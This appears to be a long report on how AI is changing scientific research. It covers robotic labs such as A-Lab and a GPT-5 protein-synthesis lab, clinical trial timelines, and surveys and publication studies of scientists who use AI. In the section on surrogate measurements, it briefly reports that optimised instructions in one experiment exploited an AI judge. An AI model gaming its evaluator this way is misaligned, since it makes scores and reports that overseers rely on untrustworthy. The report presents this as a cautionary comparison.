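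Most of the problems came from disorder. In an ordered crystal with two metals, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the metals share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a blend of their chloride salts. The predictions covered only ordered crystals, and Leeman and colleagues found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Ordered and disordered versions can have nearly identical X-ray patterns, so a good match with the predicted crystal doesn't rule out the known compound. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also test whether it is a known disordered compound.

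Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better, but that his team had wanted to show what a laboratory could do by itself. About two years later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. With 36 confirmed successes and that compound also removed from the list of targets, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%.

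The two groups still disagree about how many products A-Lab identified correctly, but nobody now defends the claim of 41 discoveries. The robots were fast, but a robotic laboratory with an unreliable verifier also makes mistakes quickly, and it stops working on a target once the software wrongly records a success. The same confusion has recurred. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, discusses a compound that Microsoft's MatterGen model proposed as new and that chemists then made in a disordered form. Chemists had already reported that disordered compound in 1972.

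### Cheaper protein from 36,000 recipes

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds automated laboratories, chose a task with a more reliable measurement, cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacteria, so nobody has to grow modified cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from its brightness. Joy Jiao of OpenAI says in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that a good biology experiment is usually hard to design and to verify.

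In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 write recipes for 384-well plates, usually 78 recipes to a plate with four copies of each. Software rejected any plate that the robots couldn't run. The robots mixed the ingredients, kept most plates warm for about 20 hours and measured the glow, and GPT-5 used the results to write more recipes. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another group had reported in 2025.

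GPT-5 deserves credit for only part of the saving. A litre of the new mixture costs about $1,280 instead of $1,676, and it yields 27% more protein. Roughly four fifths of the saving per litre comes from using less bacterial extract and less DNA, and the robots' standard protocol fixed both amounts. GPT-5's recipes still had to raise the yield with these smaller amounts. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got internet access, data-analysis tools and the other group's paper. Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the extract just beforehand, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Smith and colleagues also took the $698 figure from the earlier publication and don't report running that recipe alongside their own.

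For part of the project, a second language model criticised and scored the designs before the robots ran them. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, so this step did not obviously help. The results may not carry over to other proteins, since one of the best recipes made only six of twelve others in easily visible amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges this limit and adds that experienced people had to improve the protocol and handle the ingredients.

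The rounds averaged a month each, although GPT-5 took only about an hour to analyse a batch and propose the next. A typical reaction took 20 hours, which is less than 3% of an average round. Most of the month went on running many plates through shared machines, finding new ingredients and fixing the process. More equipment and practice could shorten this work, and the last three rounds took only two months in total.

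### What breaks, what it costs and what robots can't do

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop everything at night. A graduate student then gets an alert, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) argues for letting people step in remotely. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes software that restarts the equipment after most unexpected faults, such as a sensor that stops responding, but calls for a person if the same fault occurs twice in a row.

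Faults that don't stop the machines can be worse than faults that do. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lists instruments that drift and chemicals that age, which can make the software's model wrong without anyone noticing. The software may conclude that a recipe has got worse when only the instrument has changed. Laboratories can catch much of this by measuring the same control samples in every batch, as Ginkgo did on every plate. Smith and colleagues found serious errors in GPT-5's designs for only two of 480 plates, one of which contained only sugars because of a mistake in converting units.

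Access to robotic laboratories is becoming fairly cheap. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo now sells runs in its laboratory from $39, and the US Department of Energy is paying for a laboratory with 97 robots, due by 2030. In a magazine feature excerpted on skybrian-links, King estimates that his newest robot scientist, Genesis, will cost £1 million to build and eventually work for a tenth of the price of human labour or less. But Smith and colleagues say that ingredients and disposable supplies, rather than staff, account for most of the cost of an automated experiment. Running ten times as many tests therefore still costs a lot more.

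Robots also can't do many of the experiments that biologists want. Nature's *Automated robot scientists spark debate over the future of lab work* says that robots are weak at tasks that need dexterity and at experiments with no clear measure of progress. Robots can easily move liquid between wells, but surgery on a mouse is hard to automate. In Argonne National Laboratory's *Inside Argonne's push toward autonomous scientific discovery*, one of the laboratory's directors says that humanoid laboratory robots might be 10 to 15 years away. Codon's 2023 essay *AI for Science* says that laboratories for hire had struggled to attract academics because they use many different methods that are difficult to turn into code.

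Some researchers get round these limits by choosing something easy to make and measure. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a target. Chemists can make these without growing cells. When tests showed that the strands also stuck to the wrong targets, the agents found the cause in the raw sequencing data and switched to other families of shapes. These agents were more flexible than Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which never fundamentally changed course, but the aptamer tests had given a clear sign that something was wrong.

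### Learning from few, late and noisy results

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review by Marinka Zitnik, who works on AI for medicine at Harvard, and her colleagues, considers what an AI scientist should do when results are scarce. It points out that AI in biomedicine, unlike AI in mathematics, has to learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. For example, an agent might get ten results in a year, each months after the decision that led to it, and some of them wrong.

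An agent that can't make many attempts can learn more from each result if it keeps a list of hypotheses and revises their probabilities, as Adam did. Suppose a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true. A good test detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the probability to 80%. A noisy test with rates of 60% and 30% only doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 33%. The noisy test needs four positive results in a row to reach 80%, provided that their errors are independent. If each test takes three months, that takes a year instead of three months.

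Zitnik and colleagues want AI to review its hypotheses continuously as results arrive, and to keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This should help when results are slow to arrive, since an agent that learns in autumn that a mouse study failed can look up the assumption that prompted it in spring. Scientists would still choose which experiments to run. The review doesn't test this plan, and they say that evidence for the full loop is often still anecdotal.

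### From a drug candidate to an approved drug

In medicine, the slowest tests involve patients. A phase 1 trial mainly checks safety in a few dozen people, a phase 2 trial looks for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred, and a phase 3 trial tests the benefit properly in hundreds or thousands. In a document on drug development, OpenAI puts the path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical development. Trials averaged 89.8 months in 2014–18, up from 83.1 months in 2008–13.

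If AI made all the work before the trials instantaneous, a new drug would arrive only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, according to the speed-up formula. Choosing better drugs to test could matter more. In 2011–20, 52% of drugs passed phase 1, 29% of those passed phase 2, 58% of those passed phase 3, and regulators approved 91% of those, according to an analysis by the American trade group BIO and its partners. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 7.9%, so companies start trials of about 13 drugs for each one that reaches patients. Doubling the success rate in phase 2 would cut that to about six, though each successful drug would take as long as before.

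AI-designed drugs have only a short record in clinical trials. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 such drugs had succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had succeeded in phase 2. With only ten drugs, the true phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. This pattern would make sense if AI were already good at designing safe, drug-like molecules but not much better than people at choosing which protein to target.

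Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target of rentosertib, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is the best-known test of whether AI can do both. It was developed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scarring gradually stiffens the lungs. In the phase 2a trial, which Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and 83% of patients on the highest dose had an adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. By the end, the 18 patients on that dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

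The result is promising but far from conclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. A rough calculation from those ranges suggests that a useless drug would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, and testing three doses raised the chance that at least one would. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the next trial in July, and Insilico Medicine (2026) reported on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. The company took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to choosing the molecule, but nearly five years to get from the first human doses in late 2021 to phase 3.

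Insilico calls this the first phase 3 trial of a drug made with generative AI. A broader definition would include zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that has got further. Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it with simulations of molecular physics and some machine learning, and Takeda reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Other drugs found with AI have failed. Recursion used AI analysis of cell images to pick an existing molecule, REC-994, as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Early scans looked encouraging, but longer follow-up didn't confirm the benefit, and the company dropped the drug in 2025.

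### Biology, recruitment and regulation

A slow disease makes for a slow trial, but a company can shorten the trial by enrolling more patients. Suppose patients with pulmonary fibrosis lose about 220 millilitres of lung capacity a year and a drug halves the loss. The benefit is 110 millilitres after a year but only about 25 after 12 weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of d, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

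15.7 × (s ÷ d)²

patients in each group, where s measures how much patients vary. The rentosertib trial implies that s is about 200 millilitres. If it stays the same over time, a one-year trial needs about 50 patients per group and a 12-week trial nearly 1,000. Halving the length of a trial takes four times as many patients, and even then it can't reveal side effects that take a year to appear.

Trials can recruit patients very quickly in the right conditions. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after its organisers had drafted the protocol. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. The trial was fast partly because hospitals all over the country took part and the forms were short. It was also fast because hospitals were full of COVID-19 patients and 28 days was long enough to see who survived.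 A trial in a rare disease could use short forms too, but it would still have few patients to recruit.

A standard American regulatory review lasts about a year, so abolishing it would save roughly an eighth of the median 8.3 years. In 2025 American regulators introduced vouchers that promise some companies a decision in one or two months. Regulation also adds time earlier, through ethics approvals, inspections and requirements for larger trials, but some of that time produces evidence that patients need and can't be cut without losing it.

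### Simulations and surrogate measurements

A simulation can replace some tests if its makers can check it often. Stanford HAI reports that FourCastNet 3, an AI weather model, produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier methods. Forecasters can then check its predictions against each day's weather. In 2025, several groups released "virtual cell" models meant to predict how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes. These models have no such daily check, and Stanford HAI notes that researchers still need laboratory experiments to confirm the predictions.

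Doctors can also save time with a surrogate, a measurement that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. The amount of HIV in the blood is a good surrogate. Regulators have approved HIV drugs because the drugs suppressed the virus for 24 or 48 weeks, without waiting to see how many patients developed AIDS.

Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack proved to be a bad surrogate for the risk of death. Patients with these extra beats die more often, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested two such drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs reduced the extra beats but increased deaths, because they could also trigger a more dangerous rhythm.

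This danger is greater when an AI searches for the candidate with the best surrogate score. A search through millions of molecules can find the ones that do well in a dish for reasons that don't apply in a body, just as the optimised instructions in Yang and Shi's experiment exploited an AI judge. Scannell and Bosley calculated in 2016 that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation between a laboratory model and results in patients by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. By that estimate, a robotic laboratory that ran 100 times as many tests could lose the entire benefit by switching to a slightly less realistic assay.

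### Which delays money can remove

| Cause of delay | What could shorten it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Queues, breakdowns and missing supplies | More machines, spare parts, remote repairs | Very little |
| Contracts, approvals and reviews | Standard forms, more reviewers | Time to find real problems |
| Recruitment | More hospitals, simpler trials | The limited number of people with a rare disease |
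| Growth of cells and animals | Running batches in parallel, cell-free methods | About three weeks for a mouse pregnancy, for example |
| Slow disease | More patients, good surrogates | Late benefits and late side effects |
| Ageing | A reliable surrogate, if someone finds one | Two to three years for a mouse's lifespan, decades for a person's |

Money works best on the first three rows, and on the others it mostly buys parallel tests.

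Ageing is the extreme case, because a treatment's effect on health takes years to measure. TAME, a proposed trial of whether the diabetes drug metformin delays age-related disease, was designed to follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years. Researchers hope to shorten such trials by measuring a surrogate, such as chemical marks on DNA that change with age. But they would first have to show that a drug that improves the marks also keeps people healthy, which requires at least one long trial. Even in ageing research, though, money could have removed the first delay, since TAME's organisers spent years looking for funding.

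## Surveys and publication records of scientists who use AI

If testing is the slow step, scientists who use AI should have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, analysed a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, and compiled a list of about 2,690 specialised AI models, such as AlphaFold.

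### Seven hours a week

About three quarters of the scientists said AI saved them time, and the average saving was 6.9 hours a week. According to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, they spent nearly 30% of the saved time on producing more research, about 20% on experiments and data collection, and about 20% on harder problems.

These answers give a rough value for the speed-up formula. A scientist who saves 6.9 hours of a 45-hour week, or about 15%, can do the same work in 38.1 hours, about 1.2 times as fast. But counting hours of work underestimates how much tests delay research, since a two-week cell assay may need only a few hours of anyone's attention.

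Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who co-led the study, as saying that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If someone saves 6.9 hours but spends a quarter of that on checking, the net saving is 5.2 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.13, unless their estimate already allowed for checking.

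People can also be badly wrong about how much time they save. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so most of the scientists probably do save time, but the figure of 6.9 hours is only their impression.

### More hypotheses than tests

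When Codreanu and colleagues asked scientists what held research back most, the most common answer was physical experiments and data collection, named by 24% overall and 30% in the physical sciences and engineering. About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as these, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

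This is fairly direct evidence of a validation bottleneck, but most of the scientists didn't report one, and three quarters named something else as their main constraint.

A backlog can also grow without AI. DeepTech深科技 gives the example of a laboratory that used to think of ten good candidates a month and test eight. With AI, it thinks of 100 and can test only ten. But its backlog was already growing by two a month before AI, so its scientists could truthfully have reported a growing backlog either way. A better question would be whether the backlog is growing faster than it used to. American laboratories have also faced cuts in federal funding, which would lengthen the queue for experiments even if nobody had more ideas.

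The survey also didn't look at the quality of the untested hypotheses, according to Codreanu, who told Gamble (2026) in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that he suspects many are worth considering.

Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of the time AI saved them on validation. Their validation can require wet-lab work, so the time they spend checking is partly the same delay as the bottleneck downstream. Computational fields avoid the wet lab, but large simulations can be expensive too.

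The survey also asked how AI affects the choice of problems. More than 60% of the scientists said it had broadened their research or made it more ambitious. But nearly half said it pushed them towards safer projects, with plenty of data and clear criteria for success, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky ones. The same person could report both broader research and safer projects. For example, a chemist could use AI to borrow a method from physics, then apply it to a problem that was certain to produce a paper.

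With 637 respondents, a figure like 44% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Recruitment could affect the figure more, because the researchers used online panels, which Hall notes may have attracted frequent users of AI. Almost 47% of respondents used AI daily, and only 7% used it rarely or never.

Google also has an interest in the results. Fifteen of the report's 18 authors list an affiliation with Google or Google DeepMind, and the company offers scientists AI tools through *Gemini for Science*. Manyika (2026), one of the 18, promoted the company's work in the same week in *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives*. The saving of seven hours is favourable to Google, but the time spent checking and the pull towards safe projects are less flattering.

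### What scientists ask AI to do

Records of conversations don't depend on memory, but companies have to work out which users are doing science. Google's researchers removed conversations about schoolwork and private matters, kept occupations in which research is common, and used a classifier to pick out the scientific work. That left about 360,000 conversations. Around 42% concerned data analysis and modelling, and 14% writing up and communicating research. People in core research jobs used Gemini about 2.7 times as much as their share of employment would suggest.

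Scientists mostly use language models and specialised models for different jobs. A biologist might use Gemini to write code for a statistical test and AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape. The specialised models on the list cover all 26 broad fields and 83% of the subfields in a large catalogue of research.

In OpenAI's records, by contrast, reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use, according to *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The companies offer different products and sort conversations differently, so neither set of figures describes scientists in general.

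The OpenAI study also gives some idea of how far scientists delegate their taste. OpenAI's summary of the findings, *Science at the Frontier*, reports that 68% used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. But according to OpenAI figures cited in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026), ideas and hypotheses made up only about 7% of scientific requests in June and July 2026. Scientists looking for a new direction often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked for criticism or refinements.

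In an OpenAI survey, 98% of scientists said they expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but the survey drew on people who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When *Nature* polled 1,907 scientists in June 2026, 63% said the risks of using AI tools to help analyse data and literature outweighed the benefits, and almost 60% thought they would fall behind without AI (BizPac Review, 2026).

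Widespread use of AI does not prove that scientists think it is good for science. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a global survey in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, but only 22% of the American respondents thought it would improve the quality of their work.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the research sessions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises another finding, that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they consider hardest. Both findings fit the argument that AI advances where answers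 are easy to check, although a programming tool would attract programmers anyway.

Anthropic also estimated that AI, if scientists used it fully, could take over between 27% and 52% of the hours in a new piece of research, with a median of 38%. If those hours fell to zero, research would go 1.6 times as fast at the median. The scientists in Google's survey report saving much less, about 15% of a 45-hour week. Either they use only part of what the tools can do, or Anthropic's estimate is too high.

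### The output of scientists who use AI

Publication records cover far more people than any survey. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They first posted the study in 2024, and *Nature* published it in 2026.

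They trained a small language model to recognise, from a paper's title and abstract, whether the research had used AI. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts, and it identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total. Many of these used methods much older than chatbots, such as support vector machines, which sort data into classes.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

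These ratios do not measure the effect of AI, because Hao and colleagues classify scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, and someone who publishes more has more chances to do so. If AI made no difference to productivity and every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using it, a scientist with three papers would have a 2% chance of counting as an AI user, while one with 30 papers would have a 20% chance. The AI users would still be more productive on average.

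Rich laboratories may also publish more and take up new methods sooner. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage for scientists who used AI when they compared scientists whose careers had started similarly. This comparison removes some of the differences between people, but it doesn't remove the effect of counting if the scientists published their AI papers later. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

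*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) makes a better comparison. It follows the same authors before and after they started writing with a language model, alongside similar authors who hadn't started, which reduces the effect of lasting differences between people, such as talent. The study covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024.

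To identify AI users, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They then looked for words typical of the model in later abstracts. They counted an author as a user from the first paper that showed clear signs of AI.

The output of scientists who used AI rose by 36% in an archive used largely by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, by 53% in one for biology, and by 60% in one for the social sciences. The rise was largest, up to 89%, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This pattern suggests that much of the benefit came from easier writing in English, which helps scientists publish their findings but doesn't help them make discoveries.

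Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of AI adoption is a weak point in their study. The detector can identify new users only when they post a paper, so the apparent start of AI use may coincide with a productive spell that would have happened anyway. The detector also misses people who heavily edit what the model writes.

### Polished papers and good papers

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined quality, using publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure. Papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. Complex, polished writing used to be weak evidence of careful work, but with AI it has become weak evidence of careless work. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

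This result doesn't show that AI papers are worse on average, and even a fall in average quality wouldn't show that science was worse off. With 36% more papers, the total number of good papers would fall only if the share of good ones dropped by more than about 27%. However, reviewers and readers would have to find the good papers among more bad ones.

Publication is also a poor measure of discovery, because by mid-2024 it may still be unclear whether a paper written in 2023 is right.

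### Whether research is getting narrower

Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics by converting each paper into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how widely samples of papers were spread. AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range than other papers, and the difference appeared in all six sciences. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. AI papers seem to cluster mainly because scientists use AI most on topics where data are plentiful.

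Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but their measurement doesn't show this. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so they could cover a very narrow range of topics without narrowing the range covered by science as a whole. Papers that share any one method may well cover a narrower range than the rest of science. Comparing AI papers with those that use another method, such as X-ray crystallography, would help show whether AI is unusual.

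*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to find out whether science as a whole had changed. It measured how much the vocabulary differed between random pairs of papers from each year.

Topics in physics and mathematics stayed about as varied as they were before ChatGPT. Papers in computer science became more alike, but they had been doing so steadily since well before then. In health and the life sciences, papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, largely because journals had been standardising their formats. Most of the change disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions. They think that stock phrases they missed probably account for the rest.

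AI has clearly affected the wording of papers. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore", and 199 became less frequent, including "good". The number of papers in computer science and physics also grew faster. But most other trends continued.

| Study | What counts as AI use | What it compares | Result on breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Using AI as a research method | AI papers with other papers | AI papers cover 4.63% less ground |
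| Kusumegi and colleagues | Writing with a language model | Authors before and after they start, and non-users | Users cite more books, and newer and less-cited papers |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Not identified for individual papers | All papers before and after 2022 | Little sign that language models narrowed topics |

The three results can all be true. A biologist might read more widely with a chatbot's help and still apply AI to the same popular data set as everyone else, while her field hardly changes. Bekkerman and colleagues could also miss small changes among AI users, because they average over everybody. None of these measures can distinguish a paper that opens a new field from a dull one with the same vocabulary.

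### More papers without more progress

Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could raise scientists' output and still leave science worse off. The number of papers has grown exponentially, but by several measures the number of breakthroughs has not kept up, a gap they call the production-progress paradox. It opened before most scientists used AI, and they blame it largely on institutions that reward people for publishing a lot.

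If that is the cause, AI makes it easier to produce papers when science already has too many. More papers leave reviewers less time for each one and make unusual ideas harder to notice. AI also makes some errors easier to make. Kapoor and Narayanan's review identified more than 600 papers affected by mistakes in the use of machine learning, such as testing a model on data it had already learned from. They write in *Could AI slow science?* that AI has so far been, on balance, an unhealthy shock to science.

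The paradox may have a different cause. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argue, each breakthrough takes more work, so scientists would produce more papers per breakthrough even if nobody rewarded them for quantity. Keeping progress steady would also take ever more research effort, some of which AI can supply cheaply. AI may also extend what scientists can attempt. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can compare enormous numbers of candidate theories with the data and propose experiments to choose between them.

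Evidence from mathematics supports this reply. The 32 much-discussed problems resolved within six months measure progress rather than paper output, and nearly all were resolved after Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay. This evidence supports the reply less strongly in biology, where slow experiments are a bottleneck that extra reasoning can't remove. To settle the question there, researchers would need to count something other than papers, such as findings that other laboratories have confirmed or treatments that work in patients.

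### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which appeared to measure AI's effect on scientists' output. It described an American company that had given its 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials. According to The Decoder's summary, the paper claimed that teams with AI produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and came up with 17% more product innovations. It also described a survey about why some scientists were better than others at judging the AI's suggestions, so it seemed to offer evidence about scientific taste as well.

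Futurism reported that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the findings. The study also impressed a Nobel laureate in economics, according to Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI*.

On 16 May 2025, MIT's economics department announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that a confidential review had concluded that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked the preprint site to remove the paper. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) had cited the study 16 days earlier, and its editors then added a note.

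The paper's figures are therefore not evidence for or against AI. Most readers had little reason to be suspicious, because the paper included many convincing details, such as a survey with 447 replies and a comparison of its response rate with those of similar surveys. But it didn't name the company, so outsiders couldn't check the data. Nobody has raised comparable doubts about the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic studies, but outsiders can't inspect the conversations those companies analysed either, so readers have to trust their classifications.

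Somebody could still run the experiment that the paper described. A company could give an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its research teams, so that the two groups were equally talented and enthusiastic on average, and have an outside laboratory make and test the materials that both groups proposed. The company would have to persuade the other teams to work without AI long enough to produce a result, which would be difficult if most of their scientists already use it every day.
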